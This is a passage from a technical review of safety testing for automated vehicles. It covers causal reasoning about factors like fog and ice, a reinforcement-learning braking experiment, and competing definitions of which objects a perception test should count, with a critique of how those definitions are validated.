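The figure of 0.055 is the collision rate in cold, damp weather, when half the stops are on ice. The calculation for "no fog" gives the same result. This method, called back-door adjustment, works if the analyst has measured variables that block every path between fog and collisions that starts with an arrow into fog, and if none of those variables is an effect of fog. In this graph, adjusting for the weather alone is enough.

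The causal diagram for a car that relies on cameras needs an arrow from fog to collision, because fog delays detection. If fog doubles the car's collision rate on both surfaces, its overall rate would be 3.8% if there were fog at every stop and 1.9% if there were none. Fog is a cause here, but comparing the raw rates of 9.2% in fog and 1.2% without it still exaggerates its effect. Neurohr and colleagues distinguish phenomena that affect human traffic from those that matter only because a vehicle relies on sensors. Records of human accidents are unlikely to reveal the second kind.

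The records can also fail to reveal a cause. If human drivers slow down enough on ice, they may crash no more often there than elsewhere, and ice will show no association with accidents, even though a vehicle that doesn't slow down will still slide. This is a good reason to let experts keep a phenomenon in the analysis even when the statistics don't support including it.

### Evidence for the arrows

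The conclusions are reliable only if the graph is correct. In their main example, Koopmann and colleagues draw a graph with dozens of variables for a friction coefficient of 0.4 or less between tyre and road. Engineers would have to measure nine of these variables, including tyre temperature, tyre pressure and wheel slip, to estimate how such low friction affects criticality. The researchers assume that no other vehicle affects what the ego vehicle does, because drivers who react to one another can create loops in the graph. The example contains no measurements, which they leave to future work.

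A wrong graph can also fit some of the data. In the heavy-rain example, an imaginary expert gets the frequency of heavy rain exactly right but draws the wrong causes for it. Comparing the predicted frequency with the true one does not reveal the mistake.

An experiment would be more convincing, but testers can't responsibly put black ice on a public road. In a simulator they can set the variables themselves, but the experiment is informative only if the simulator models the right causal connections. If its friction calculation leaves out ice, adding ice has no effect in the simulation, even though ice is dangerous on a real road.

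*Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) examined whether the car model affects the number of infractions in CARLA, a driving simulator. The expected effect was zero, since a good driver should do equally well in any car. The tests ran every scenario with both a Lincoln and a BMW, so the scenarios could not explain any difference between the cars. Two trained driving programs did worse in the BMW, so a tester who relied on that expectation would have left out a variable that affected the results.

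Other researchers try to discover the causal graph automatically. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) generated one for each of 200 driving scenarios and found with a statistical toolbox that the graphs captured the causal mechanisms in the data. The result is encouraging for simulated tests, but the method can't reveal a cause that is missing from the simulator.

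### Three tests for added knowledge

Grundt and colleagues apply intervention to the driving software itself. They take a trained model that breaks a requirement, add a piece of knowledge to it and test the model again. "Knowledge" means information that experts, studies or experiments support, though it may still be false. Engineers can add it by changing the model's architecture, inputs or training.

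Their main definition, ODD-relevance, relates a requirement *R*, an initial model and some knowledge *K*. Adding *K* is ODD-relevant if:

1. the initial model does not satisfy *R* in the ODD;
2. engineers can add *K* to it by some means of integration and some training process;
3. the resulting model satisfies *R* in the ODD.

If the new model still breaks *R* but is strictly more successful than the old one, adding *K* is partly ODD-relevant.

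Testers cannot check every situation in an ODD, so Grundt and colleagues also define a scenario-relevance indication. It has the same conditions, except that the tester checks *R* only in a chosen set of runs of one scenario. If the initial model fails 3 of 100 runs and the new one passes all 100, the tester has an indication that *K* is relevant. This is weaker than proof, because the new model might fail a run outside that set.

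The second condition requires only that *some* way of adding the knowledge works. A failed attempt therefore doesn't show that the knowledge is irrelevant, since the training may have been too short. To help find the reason for a failure, Grundt and colleagues use three tests:

- **Knowledge infusion:** does the new model behave as *K* requires?
- **Knowledge preservation:** does it pass every run that the initial model passed?
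- **Requirement satisfaction:** does it satisfy *R* in every run?

| Infused | Preserved | Requirement met | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | *K* is relevant in this scenario |
| Yes | Yes | No | *K* may be partly relevant if the new model passes more runs, otherwise irrelevant |
| Yes | No | No | As above, but *K* may also conflict with what the model had learned |
| No | Yes | Yes | *K* may be contradictory or conflict with earlier learning |
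| No | Yes | No | The knowledge, the model or the training may be inadequate |
| No | No | No | As above, but more training is less likely to help |
| Yes or no | No | Yes | Impossible, because a model that meets *R* in every run has lost no earlier success |

### The braking experiment

Grundt and colleagues tried the procedure on a simulated car that had to stop between 2 and 15 metres from a stationary obstacle. The driver was a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error from rewards. It received only the car's speed and distance to the obstacle, and it controlled only the acceleration, because the steering was fixed. The car started 70 to 100 metres from the obstacle at 10 to 30 m/s (36 to 108 km/h). The agent trained for one million steps, or about 4,000 attempts.

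The researchers then tested the agent with friction coefficients of 0.8 for a dry road, 0.4 for a wet one and 0.2 for ice. It met the requirement on the dry road but hit the obstacle on the wet and icy ones. The agent seemed to lack the knowledge that lower friction calls for different braking.

The researchers varied the friction during training and gave the agent the current friction coefficient as a third input. After fewer than 500,000 training steps, the new agent passed every wet run and more than half of the icy ones. Grundt and colleagues report that it preserved the first agent's successes and needed more training. They also report that it failed some dry runs, which is hard to reconcile with full preservation if the first agent had passed them all. After one million steps, the agent passed every run on all three surfaces, so friction met the definition of scenario-relevant knowledge.

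Two other agents received a correlate instead of the friction coefficient. One received the visibility, either 20 or 100 metres, because rear-end collisions often happen in bad visibility. The other received the speed of the surrounding traffic, either 5 or 27 m/s, because traffic tends to be slow on snowy roads. These correlations held in the agents' training scenarios.

| Agent's extra input | Passed | Failed |
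|---|---|---|
| Friction | Every run | None |
| Visibility | Ice with bad visibility; dry road with good visibility; wet road | Ice with good visibility; dry road with bad visibility |
| Speed of surrounding traffic | Ice with slow traffic; dry road with fast traffic; wet road | Ice with fast traffic; dry road with slow traffic |

Both agents did better than the first one, so Grundt and colleagues call the correlates "partly relevant". One kind of failure is probably more serious than the other. An agent that treats ice as a dry road is likely to hit the obstacle, while one that treats a dry road as ice may merely stop more than 15 metres away.

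Only the combinations that broke the correlation between visibility and friction exposed the problem. If the test suite had contained just icy roads with bad visibility and dry roads with good visibility, the visibility agent would have passed every run, and the procedure would have rated visibility as highly as friction. The definition of relevance therefore separates causes from correlates only if the tester includes runs in which one occurs without the other.

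At one point the article describes all the examples after the first as theoretical, but the researchers trained and tested agents for both correlations. They discuss only one example purely in theory, a car that must keep at least half a metre of space to the side while turning. The knowledge to be added is a limit of 3 m/s² on sideways acceleration on icy roads. With a friction coefficient of 0.2, however, the tyres can supply only about 2 m/s², so a car could obey this rule and still slide. Both tests are worth running because the car might pass the infusion test and fail the requirement.

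### Simulated ice and a missing comparison

The experiment is a useful demonstration, but the task was very simple, with one straight lane, one stationary obstacle and perfect readings of speed and distance. Bad visibility did not prevent the agent from seeing the obstacle, so the simulation left out the most obvious way fog causes crashes. The result therefore does not show that fog is a mere correlate of failure for a real car.

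The simulated ice was also unrealistic. With a friction coefficient of 0.2, a real car on a level road cannot brake harder than about 0.2 × 9.81 = 1.96 m/s². It needs 20² / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 102 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and about 229 metres from 30 m/s. The agent never had more than 100 metres, yet it passed every icy run, including those that started at 20, 25 and 30 m/s. This is probably because a formula adds the effect of friction to the agent's chosen braking, when friction should limit how hard the car can brake.

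A more basic problem is that the successful agent differed from the first in two ways: it had trained on several levels of friction, and it had a friction reading as an extra input. The researchers did not report an agent with varied training but no friction reading. Such an agent might have done well, because it would still receive its speed and distance at every step and could brake harder whenever it was slowing too little. The visibility and traffic-speed agents show that an extra input is not enough if it is misleading, but they do not show that the successful agent needed one.

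Grundt and colleagues, unlike Rakow, do not require a package to be minimal, so one containing both the friction coefficient and the obstacle's colour could also count as relevant. They let test engineers decide whether to look for a smaller package.

### Correlates that a system has learned to use

By the standard of intervention, visibility is a cause of the visibility agent's failures, not merely a correlate. If the road stays icy and the visibility changes from bad to good, the agent goes from passing to failing. Visibility has no effect on the tyres or brakes, but it affects the outcome because the agent learned to rely on it.

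Tests of a learned system may need to vary a factor even if it only accompanies human accidents and doesn't cause them. Engineers who wrote the braking rules themselves can look up which inputs affect braking, but with a neural network they usually have to find out by testing. If they leave out fog because it is harmless to human drivers, they could miss a factor that affects the network's braking.

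Testers can guard against this by combining factors that rarely occur together. In the example of 100,000 stops, only 2% were on ice without fog, but in a simulator that combination can make up a quarter of the runs. Testers cannot try every combination, so they will usually have to concentrate on the correlates that were strongest in the training data. If a car has learned to slow down near kindergartens, for example, they should also test how it responds to children where there is no kindergarten.

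## Which objects a perception test must count

After choosing what to put in a scene, such as ice, fog or children, testers must still decide which objects in it the perception system has to find. They usually run a detector on recorded drives in which people have marked the position of each object. An object the detector fails to report is a miss, and a reported object that does not exist is a false detection. Testers then calculate averages such as recall, the share of real objects the detector found, and precision, the share of reported objects that are real.

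These averages give every object the same weight. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, compare a pedestrian crossing in front of the ego vehicle with a car 50 metres behind it driving the other way. A detector that misses only the car has the same recall as one that misses only the pedestrian, but missing the pedestrian may lead to her death.

The same is true of false detections. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) point out in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* that a detector that always reports a phantom car directly in front of the ego vehicle can get roughly the same average score as one that always reports it 30 metres behind.

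Testers need a criterion for which objects to count. Researchers have based this criterion on an object's distance or visibility, on whether it limits the ego vehicle's safe actions, on whether the two could collide, and on how much it changes a planner's output.

### Cut-offs by distance or visibility

A cut-off is the simplest criterion. KITTI, a widely used collection of recorded drives, counts only objects above a certain height in the camera image. nuScenes, a set of 1,000 short recordings from Boston and Singapore, sets a maximum distance for each class of object. Mori, Storms and Peters (2023), in *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories*, call such limits arbitrary heuristics. However, they are easy to apply and require no knowledge of the vehicle's brakes or software.

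A visibility cut-off, which leaves out objects that the sensors barely registered or missed, can hide a detector's worst failures. The nuScenes dataset includes an object only if the sensors registered at least one point on it. A dark car that reflects too little laser light to register is left off the list of objects to detect, so the detector gets no penalty for missing it. That may be fair if only the software is under test. If the sensors are under test too, *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (Hoss, 2023) recommends compiling the list with better sensors than the vehicle's own.

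The trouble with a fixed distance is that a fast vehicle needs more room to stop than a slow one. Suppose a broken-down lorry is blocking the lane. The ego vehicle is travelling at speed *v* and takes time *t* to react. In the worst case it is still accelerating at rate *a* during that time, because it has not yet responded to the lorry. It then brakes at rate *b*. Before it stops, it covers

distance = *v*·*t* + ½·*a*·*t*² + (*v* + *a*·*t*)² / (2*b*).

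The first two terms are the distance covered during the reaction time, and the last is the braking distance from the higher speed. With *a* = 3 m/s², the formula gives:

| Speed | Reaction time | Braking | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 1 s | 6 m/s² | 26 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 1 s | 6 m/s² | 122 m |
| 30 m/s | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 98 m |
| 30 m/s | 2 s | 6 m/s² | 174 m |
| 30 m/s | 1 s | 3 m/s² | 213 m |

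A 50-metre cut-off is therefore almost twice as long as necessary at 10 m/s, so a test that used it would count irrelevant objects in town. At 30 m/s the cut-off is much too short, so the test would leave out relevant objects on the motorway.

Which objects are relevant depends as much on the vehicle's assumed braking and reaction time as on its speed. If a vehicle travelling at 30 m/s reacts within 1 second and brakes at 6 m/s², a lorry 150 metres ahead does not yet constrain it, so the test may leave the lorry out. If the vehicle brakes at only 3 m/s², or takes 2 seconds to react, the same lorry is relevant. A manufacturer that assumes strong brakes and quick reactions gets a shorter list of objects to detect, so someone should check both figures on the actual vehicle, including in bad weather. The reaction time includes the time perception takes, so a slow detector needs a longer range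 than a fast one.

### Limits on safe action

Mori and colleagues extend this reasoning to moving vehicles. They call an object relevant if, in the worst case the uncertainties allow, its presence would limit the ego vehicle's safe actions by requiring it to do something or refrain from something. Otherwise, the object is irrelevant. This definition does not depend on the details of any planner, provided the planner meets certain minimum rules, which the researchers take from German traffic law.

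Their setting is a motorway, but they assume that the tester has no reliable map of its lanes. They therefore look at movement along the straight line between the two vehicles, since any collision requires that distance to shrink to zero. Whether each vehicle is moving towards or away from the other gives four cases, and a fifth covers merging:

| Relative motion | Typical case | What the ego vehicle must do |
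|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle approaches, other moves away | Following a car | Be able to stop behind it, even if it brakes suddenly |
| Ego vehicle moves away, other approaches | A car following behind | Avoid hindering it by braking needlessly or driving too slowly |
| Both approach | Oncoming traffic | Come to a standstill before the other vehicle hits it |
| Both move away | Vehicles on opposite sides of the road that have passed each other | The same, in case the other vehicle reverses direction |
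| Other vehicle approaches along a lane that the ego vehicle could enter | Merging | Reach the other vehicle's speed without hindering it |

More than one case can apply to the same pair of vehicles, and the object is relevant if any of them makes it so.

When the ego vehicle follows another, the worst case is that it accelerates throughout its reaction time while the car in front brakes as hard as physics allows. Let *D* be the ego vehicle's stopping distance from the formula above, *d* the gap between the vehicles, *v*₂ the speed of the car in front and *a* the maximum acceleration or braking that the tyres permit. The car in front is relevant if

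*d* + *v*₂² / (2*a*) ≤ *D*.

The second term is the distance the car in front covers while braking. Mori and colleagues set *a* at 10 m/s², the ego vehicle's guaranteed braking at 7 m/s² and its reaction time at 1.5 seconds, a typical figure for a surprised human driver. At 30 m/s, *D* is then about 201 metres. A stationary car is relevant up to that distance, but a car also travelling at 30 m/s is relevant only up to 201 − 45 = 156 metres. The same calculation with the roles swapped applies to a car behind, so one 150 metres back can be relevant.

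Oncoming traffic is relevant from much farther away. The ego vehicle needs *T* = 1.5 + (30 + 15) / 7 ≈ 7.9 seconds to stop, and in the worst case the other vehicle accelerates towards it all that time. If the other vehicle also starts at 30 m/s, it covers

*v*₂·*T* + ½·*a*·*T*² ≈ 238 + 314 = 552 metres,

which makes it relevant up to about 750 metres away. By then it would be travelling at almost 400 km/h, so the assumption is very cautious indeed. (The published equation leaves out the square on *T*. This looks like a misprint, because the units do not match without it, but it would reduce the result to about 480 metres.)

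The merging rule is even more cautious. The researchers assume a guaranteed acceleration of only 0.5 m/s² for the ego vehicle, so it takes 10 seconds to get from 25 to 30 m/s. A follower that starts at 30 m/s and accelerates at 10 m/s² would gain 525 metres on it in that time. With these figures, the rule excludes almost no approaching vehicles that a sensor could detect.

Mori and colleagues applied the criteria to drone recordings of German motorways. They found relevant objects up to about 250 metres away when the ego vehicle was following another vehicle, and up to 400 metres away in other cases. Each recording covers only about 420 metres of road, so the study could not have found relevant objects much farther away. Cirrus, a dataset designed for motorways, has a sensor range of only 250 metres.

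In town, the same approach excludes few objects. In *SURE-Val*, Storms, Mori and Peters (2023) added rules for junctions and for passing a parked vehicle on the opposite side of the road. They left the passing rule out of their trial, partly because the recordings do not show whether a driver intends to pass. Even without it, the criteria excluded only 10% of the objects in an area that extended 80 metres ahead, 20 metres behind and 50 metres to either side. A separate check is needed to establish whether those are the right objects to exclude.

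Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, use safety distances from responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of formal rules for careful driving. They predict the positions of all road users over the ego vehicle's braking time plus 10%, and count a missed object as safety-critical if it is predicted to come closer than the safety distance. They ignore traffic lights because drivers may run red lights.

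### Whether a collision is possible

Safety distances usually depend on assumptions about what drivers will do. Two cars in neighbouring lanes won't collide if both brake and stay in lane, but they may if they swerve towards each other. *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation* (Topan, Leung and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats an object as critical if any movements by it and the autonomous vehicle could make them collide.

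Let *z* describe the pair at the start: their relative position and heading, and their two speeds. Let *L* be the set of states in which they are in collision. The critical states are

*S* = {*z* : there are controls *u*<sub>E</sub> and *u*<sub>C</sub> that take the pair from *z* into *L* within time *T*}.

The controls are the steering and acceleration of the ego vehicle (E) and the other vehicle (C), and *T* is the time the ego vehicle needs to stop. Topan and colleagues assume that both vehicles may steer towards each other, though the ego vehicle must brake at 3.5 m/s² after a half-second reaction time. Engineers who use this kind of analysis to control a vehicle usually assume that it is trying to avoid the collision. Topan and colleagues calculate the result in advance for a grid of 7.2 million states, so looking up an object takes only a few milliseconds.

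The resulting zone changes shape with the other vehicle's speed and heading. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and needs 3.4 seconds and 19 metres to stop. A circle based on this stopping distance, with an allowance for the vehicle's size, has a radius of about 24 metres. But an oncoming car at 10 m/s covers another 34 metres in the same time, so the two can collide if they start 53 metres apart, even if the oncoming car does not accelerate. Conversely, a stationary car inside the circle may be unable to reach the ego vehicle in time because of the direction it is facing.

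Topan and colleagues call a zone complete if it contains every critical object and sound if it contains only critical ones. An incomplete zone causes wrongful exclusions, and an unsound one causes wrongful inclusions. They insist on completeness but accept some unsoundness, so their model can ignore kerbs, walls and other traffic, which can only make it harder for the two vehicles to meet. But completeness is guaranteed only for movements that the model allows. Topan and colleagues limit the other vehicle's braking and acceleration to 4.5 m/s². Many real cars can brake harder than that, and Mori and colleagues allow more than twice as much.

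More information makes the zones smaller. Knowing which manoeuvre the ego vehicle is performing reduces them by up to 76% without losing completeness, according to *Refining Obstacle Perception Safety Zones via Maneuver-Based Decomposition* (2023). According to *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), Lyssenko and colleagues use a map and assume that the ego vehicle keeps to its lane. This excludes many harmless objects but may also exclude a relevant one if the vehicle has to swerve out of its lane.

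### The effect on a planner

Philion and colleagues let a planner determine which objects matter. They trained a neural network on about 1.2 million vehicle movements from nuScenes to predict where a vehicle will be over the next few seconds, given the map and the objects around it. They run this network once with the true objects and once with the detector's output, and measure how far the two predictions differ. The result is the planning KL-divergence, or PKL:

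PKL(*A*) = Σ<sub>Δ</sub> *D*<sub>KL</sub>( *p*(*x*<sub>*t*+Δ</sub> | *o*\*) ‖ *p*(*x*<sub>*t*+Δ</sub> | *A*(*s*)) ).

Here *A* is the detector, *s* the sensor data, *o*\* the true objects up to time *t*, and *x*<sub>*t*+Δ</sub> the ego vehicle's position a time Δ later. The sum covers steps of a quarter of a second, up to 4 seconds ahead according to *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024). The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much a distribution *Q* differs from a distribution *P*:

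*D*<sub>KL</sub>(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) · ln(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)).

It is zero if the two are identical, so a perfect detector has a PKL of zero.

In practice *x* ranges over squares of 30 by 30 centimetres, but a single step with two outcomes shows how the measure works. Suppose that, with a pedestrian ahead, the planner assigns a 90% probability to stopping and 10% to driving on. If the detector misses her, the probabilities reverse, and the divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9) ≈ 1.76. If the detector instead misses a distant parked car, the probabilities change only to 88% and 12%, and the divergence is about 0.002. To measure the relevance of a single object, Philion and colleagues remove it from the list of true objects and calculate the PKL. They found that the objects with the largest effect were not always the closest. They also placed phantom objects at different points on the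 road, and the most damaging positions were mostly on the ego vehicle's likely path.

This comes close to testing directly whether leaving out an object would change what the system does, but the result holds only for the planner in use. A planner that ignores cyclists would give every cyclist a relevance of zero. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) therefore recommends validating the planner first and comparing scores only if they come from the same planner.

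PKL also measures the size of a change, not whether it makes driving more dangerous. In the example, a phantom pedestrian on an empty road would change the planner's probabilities from 10% stopping and 90% driving on to 90% stopping and 10% driving on. The divergence is again 1.76, although the error now leads to unnecessary braking rather than a collision with a pedestrian.

### What the definitions assume

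| Definition | An object counts if | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | It is near or visible enough | One limit suits every speed and direction |
| Limits on action | It could restrict what the ego vehicle may safely do | The ego vehicle obeys traffic rules after a known reaction time; its guaranteed braking is known; looking at one pair of vehicles at a time is enough |
| Reachability | Some movements of the two vehicles lead to a collision | Both stay within fixed limits of steering and acceleration; one pair at a time is enough |
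| Effect on a planner | Removing it changes the planned motion | The chosen planner responds to the right things; other road users do not react during the next few seconds |

The versions based on action limits and reachability also treat collision as essentially the only harm, so they may exclude a cyclist whom the ego vehicle frightens but could not hit.

A pairwise check can work better than removing objects one at a time. Suppose two pedestrians are crossing side by side, and the planner would stop for either of them. Removing only one doesn't change the plan, so each gets a relevance of zero, even though removing both would change the plan completely. This is the same problem as with the spare sensor. A pairwise check counts both pedestrians because it considers each one alone.

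In other cases, checking each object's interaction with the ego vehicle separately is not enough. Suppose a child runs in front of a van in the next lane and the van swerves towards the ego vehicle. The child could never reach the ego vehicle, so a pairwise check may count only the van. That would be sufficient if the ego vehicle always allowed for the worst the van could do, but it could then hardly drive in traffic. A real planner predicts what the van is likely to do, and information about the child helps with that prediction. A planner-based measure can give the child some weight, provided the planner has learned to respond to her.

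### Braking and steering effort

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, score missed and false objects separately, in physical units and without a planner. For an object ahead that moves at constant speed, they calculate the braking needed to avoid it as

*a*<sub>brake</sub> = (Δ*v*)² / (2(*R* − Δ*v*·*t*)),

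where Δ*v* is the speed at which the ego vehicle is closing in, *R* the distance and *t* the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. At 20 m/s, a stationary car 60 metres ahead requires 400 / (2 × 54) ≈ 3.7 m/s². If the detector does not find the car until it is 30 metres away, the figure rises to 8.3 m/s², which is emergency braking.

From this they derive two scores, and they add a third for steering:

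- **Maximum deceleration rate (MDR)** is the hardest braking that a missed object would have required at any moment while the detector was missing it. The full version also allows for the object's own acceleration.
- **False speed reduction (FSR)** is the average braking that a phantom object would cause, multiplied by how long the phantom lasts.
- **Lateral evasion acceleration (LEA)** is the sideways acceleration needed to steer around an object, missed or false. It equals 2*y* / *T*², where *y* is the sideways distance required and *T* the time left after the reaction.

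A phantom's duration can affect its FSR more than the braking it requires. In one scene, a phantom that required 1.46 m/s² of braking lasted 12 seconds and had an FSR of 17.5 m/s. Another required 6.4 m/s² but lasted only 1.5 seconds and had an FSR of 9.5 m/s. These scores don't predict how much speed the vehicle would lose, because the recorded vehicle never responds to the phantom and the total can keep growing. The highest score was 200 m/s, or 720 km/h.

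The scores can also change the ranking of detection systems. Kaul and colleagues report these totals for cars in nuScenes, counting an object once for as long as the error lasts:

| System | False objects | Total FSR (m/s) | Missed objects | Total MDR (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 36,239 | 60,242 | 3,252 | 7,550 |
| CenterPoint | 40,172 | 39,955 | 3,554 | 8,247 |
| BEVFusion | 3,440 | 4,723 | 3,865 | 9,766 |

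CenterPoint reported more phantoms than AB3DMOT, but its phantoms would have caused less braking. BEVFusion was by far the best on phantoms and the worst on missed cars, a trade-off that a single combined score could hide. The comparison is not entirely fair, because all three systems had to report every object with a confidence of at least 0.1, and they calibrate confidence differently.

### How the choice of area changes the error count

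Kaul and colleagues found that 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. But their results depend heavily on an earlier step, which discards objects that could not collide with the ego vehicle. They tried two versions of this step on the same detector output. With a reachability test, 98% of the missed objects passed, and 2,946 of them counted as critical. With a stricter test, which predicts a single path for each vehicle and checks whether the two paths overlap, only 2% passed and 47 counted as critical.

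Neither figure is the true number of dangerous misses. About 90% of the missed cars that counted as critical under the reachability test were outside the ego vehicle's path, often by more than 20 metres, so many were probably harmless. The stricter test can leave out collisions caused by someone changing course. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend their scores for finding errors that deserve a closer look, not for certifying that a vehicle is safe.

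Topan and colleagues found a similar effect with false detections. Of the 4,644 that a detector produced on nuScenes, 305 fell inside a circle based on stopping distance and 35 fell inside the reachability zone. Thirteen of those 35 were outside the circle. A tester who used the circle would have examined 283 false detections that are harmless under the reachability model and missed 13 that are dangerous under it.

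The choice of area can make recall go up or down. Suppose a detector produces these results on one recording:

| Objects that count | Number | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |
| Those within 50 metres | 500 | 10 | 98% |
| Those that could limit the ego vehicle's safe actions | 40 | 4 | 90% |

A developer could truthfully advertise any of these three figures. The last is the most useful for safety but the least certain, since one more miss would lower it by 2.5 percentage points.

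The rule for matching detections to real objects also matters. Kaul and colleagues accept a match if the centres are no more than 2 metres apart, so a car detected 2.1 metres from its true position counts as both a miss and a false detection. In an example from Hoss, the detector finds only the rear end of a long truck. The centres are too far apart to match, although the rear end is the relevant part for a vehicle driving behind the truck.

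Hoss also warns about excluding whole areas from a test, such as everything more than 20 metres from a road. A pedestrian just beyond that limit could be running towards a junction at 5 m/s and would reach the road in about 4 seconds, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 60 metres. Testers can remove pedestrians like this from the list of true objects before the test, or keep them in the list and leave them out of the final score. Keeping them is safer, because anyone who later doubts the 20-metre limit can recalculate the score with a different one.

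## How to check a relevance criterion

A perception score can be no more reliable than the criterion that selects the objects to be scored. Yet several researchers support their proposed criteria only with argument, or with a few scenes in which the criterion selects plausible objects. It is much harder to show that no excluded object could have contributed to harm.

### Deleting the excluded objects

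Relevance depends on what leaving something out could change, so the obvious way to check a criterion is to leave out whatever it excludes. Ideally, according to Storms and colleagues, researchers would remove the "irrelevant" road users from a driving simulator and see whether people drove differently. Because this is expensive, they replaced the drivers with a motion predictor, a neural network trained on recorded traffic to forecast where a vehicle will go. If the network forecasts a driver's path equally well without the excluded objects, the driver was presumably not responding to them.

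They used recordings from nuScenes and measured how far the network's top ten forecasts were from the path the vehicle really took. The network's answers vary a little from run to run, so they ran it ten times on each of four inputs:

| Input | Share of objects removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All objects | None | Average error of 0.96 m; repeated runs differ by 0.33 m on average |
| No objects | 100% | Change detected |
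| No vehicles within 2 m of the line along which the ego vehicle is heading | 5% | Change detected |
| Only the objects that their criteria count as relevant | 10% | No detectable change |

The Cramér–von Mises test was used to detect a change by comparing the whole distribution of errors with and without the deleted objects. Its p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two distributions were the same. For the two deliberately bad filters, the average p-value was below the threshold of 0.005. For the relevance criteria, the p-values were about as high as for two runs on identical input.

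The bad filters are the best part of the design because they show whether the test is able to fail a criterion. The second one is especially useful because it shows that the test was responding to which objects were missing, not just to how many. It removed only half as many objects as the relevance criteria did, but they included the vehicle directly ahead.

### What "no detectable change" can hide

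Even so, the test is not very sensitive. When Storms and colleagues deleted every road user, the change in the forecast errors was visible only when they enlarged the graph. Deleting only a few important ones may therefore make no visible difference.

A rough calculation shows how many could go missing. For two samples of *n* scenes each, the test statistic *T* is *n*/2 times the average squared gap between the two cumulative distributions. If a deletion affects the forecast in *k* scenes, the gap can't be larger than *k*/*n* anywhere, so, leaving aside the network's own noise,

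*T* ≤ (*n*/2) · (*k*/*n*)² = *k*² / (2*n*).

A p-value of 0.005 corresponds to a *T* of about 0.87. With 10,000 scenes, the deletion would have to affect at least 130 of them to reach that value. If a criterion wrongly excludes a pedestrian stepping into the road in 10 of the scenes, this adds at most 0.005 to *T*, so the criterion passes even if each of those ten forecasts is wrong by 20 metres. If each scene lasts six seconds, the criterion wrongly excludes one such pedestrian every 100 minutes on average.

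Rarer dangers may be missing from the data. nuScenes contains 1,000 recordings of 20 seconds each, or about five and a half hours of driving, and the test used only part of it. A situation that arises once in 1,000 hours has less than a 1% chance of appearing even in the full set. Storms and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs data with unusual and dangerous situations, and that they tried only one network and one dataset.

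The test also takes human driving as its standard. If a driver overlooked a cyclist and nothing happened, deleting the cyclist doesn't make the driver's path harder to forecast, so a criterion that excludes the cyclist passes the test.

Predictors also do not always respond to the right road users. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked people to mark every road user who influenced the recording vehicle in Waymo's motion dataset. They then deleted the unmarked road users and ran several predictors again. The average error of one predictor, MultiPath++, rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, but its error in a single scene changed by an average of 0.141 metres, up or down, which is more than a third of the original average error. Across the predictors, the error changed by more than a metre in a few scenes, and by as much as 8 metres in some.

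The average hid these changes because many forecasts got better. MultiPath++'s forecasts improved in 43% of scenes when the researchers deleted the unmarked road users, and in 43% when they deleted the marked ones. Comparing whole distributions, as Storms and colleagues do, doesn't solve the problem. If the error rises from 1 to 2 metres in one scene and falls from 2 to 1 in another, the distribution stays the same.

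Comparing the results for each scene with and without the objects that the criterion excludes would reveal changes in individual scenes. Storms and colleagues reject this method for a noisy network because they cannot separate the effect of deleting objects from chance in a single scene. However, a tester could run each scene 100 times with the excluded objects and 100 times without them, then compare the averages, which would reduce the noise about tenfold.

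### Asking people

The labels that Roelofs and colleagues collected can also serve as a standard for checking relevance criteria, because they don't depend on any formula. Five people watched each 20-second recording, with instructions to mark a road user if they were unsure. A road user counted as influential if at least one of the five marked it, and 24% of the influential ones were marked by only one person. On average, 13% of the road users in a scene were influential. Their average distance from the vehicle was 28 metres, compared with 49 metres for all road users.

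If a criterion excludes a road user whom all five people marked, it is probably wrong. But it may be right to include someone whom nobody marked, because the labels record only who influenced the vehicle on that occasion, and a safety criterion also has to cover those who could have influenced it by behaving differently. The two studies used different recordings, but this may partly explain why people left 87% of road users unmarked while the criteria of Storms and colleagues excluded only 10% of objects. The labellers also did not have to trace chains of influence. In a queue of five cars, they were expected to mark only the last one, directly in front of the vehicle, although the first could make all the others brake.

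Philion and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, two sets of detection errors in the same scene and asked which was more dangerous. In 79% of 730 responses, their choice matched the planner-based measure, PKL, rather than the nuScenes detection score, which combines average precision with errors in position, size, direction and speed.

The 79% figure doesn't show how often PKL is right overall, because the researchers picked 75 scenes in which the two measures disagreed. The survey therefore couldn't reveal detection errors that both measures rate wrongly. Some workers may also have misunderstood the question. One commented that "Herbie runs into an object" (Herbie was the researchers' name for the car), although the task was to compare detection errors. Philion and colleagues acknowledge the confusion. Since the workers only ranked pairs, their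 answers also can't show where to draw the line between relevant and irrelevant objects.

A measure that people find convincing may still be a poor guide to crashes. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, installed 16 detectors in turn in a simulated car and let it drive 36 routes with the same planner. They then checked which measures of detection quality went with fewer collisions:

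| Measure | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|
| Average precision, with near objects weighted more heavily | 0.96 |
| nuScenes detection score | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.90 |
| Average shift in the planned path | 0.77 |
| Shift in the end point of the planned path | 0.65 |

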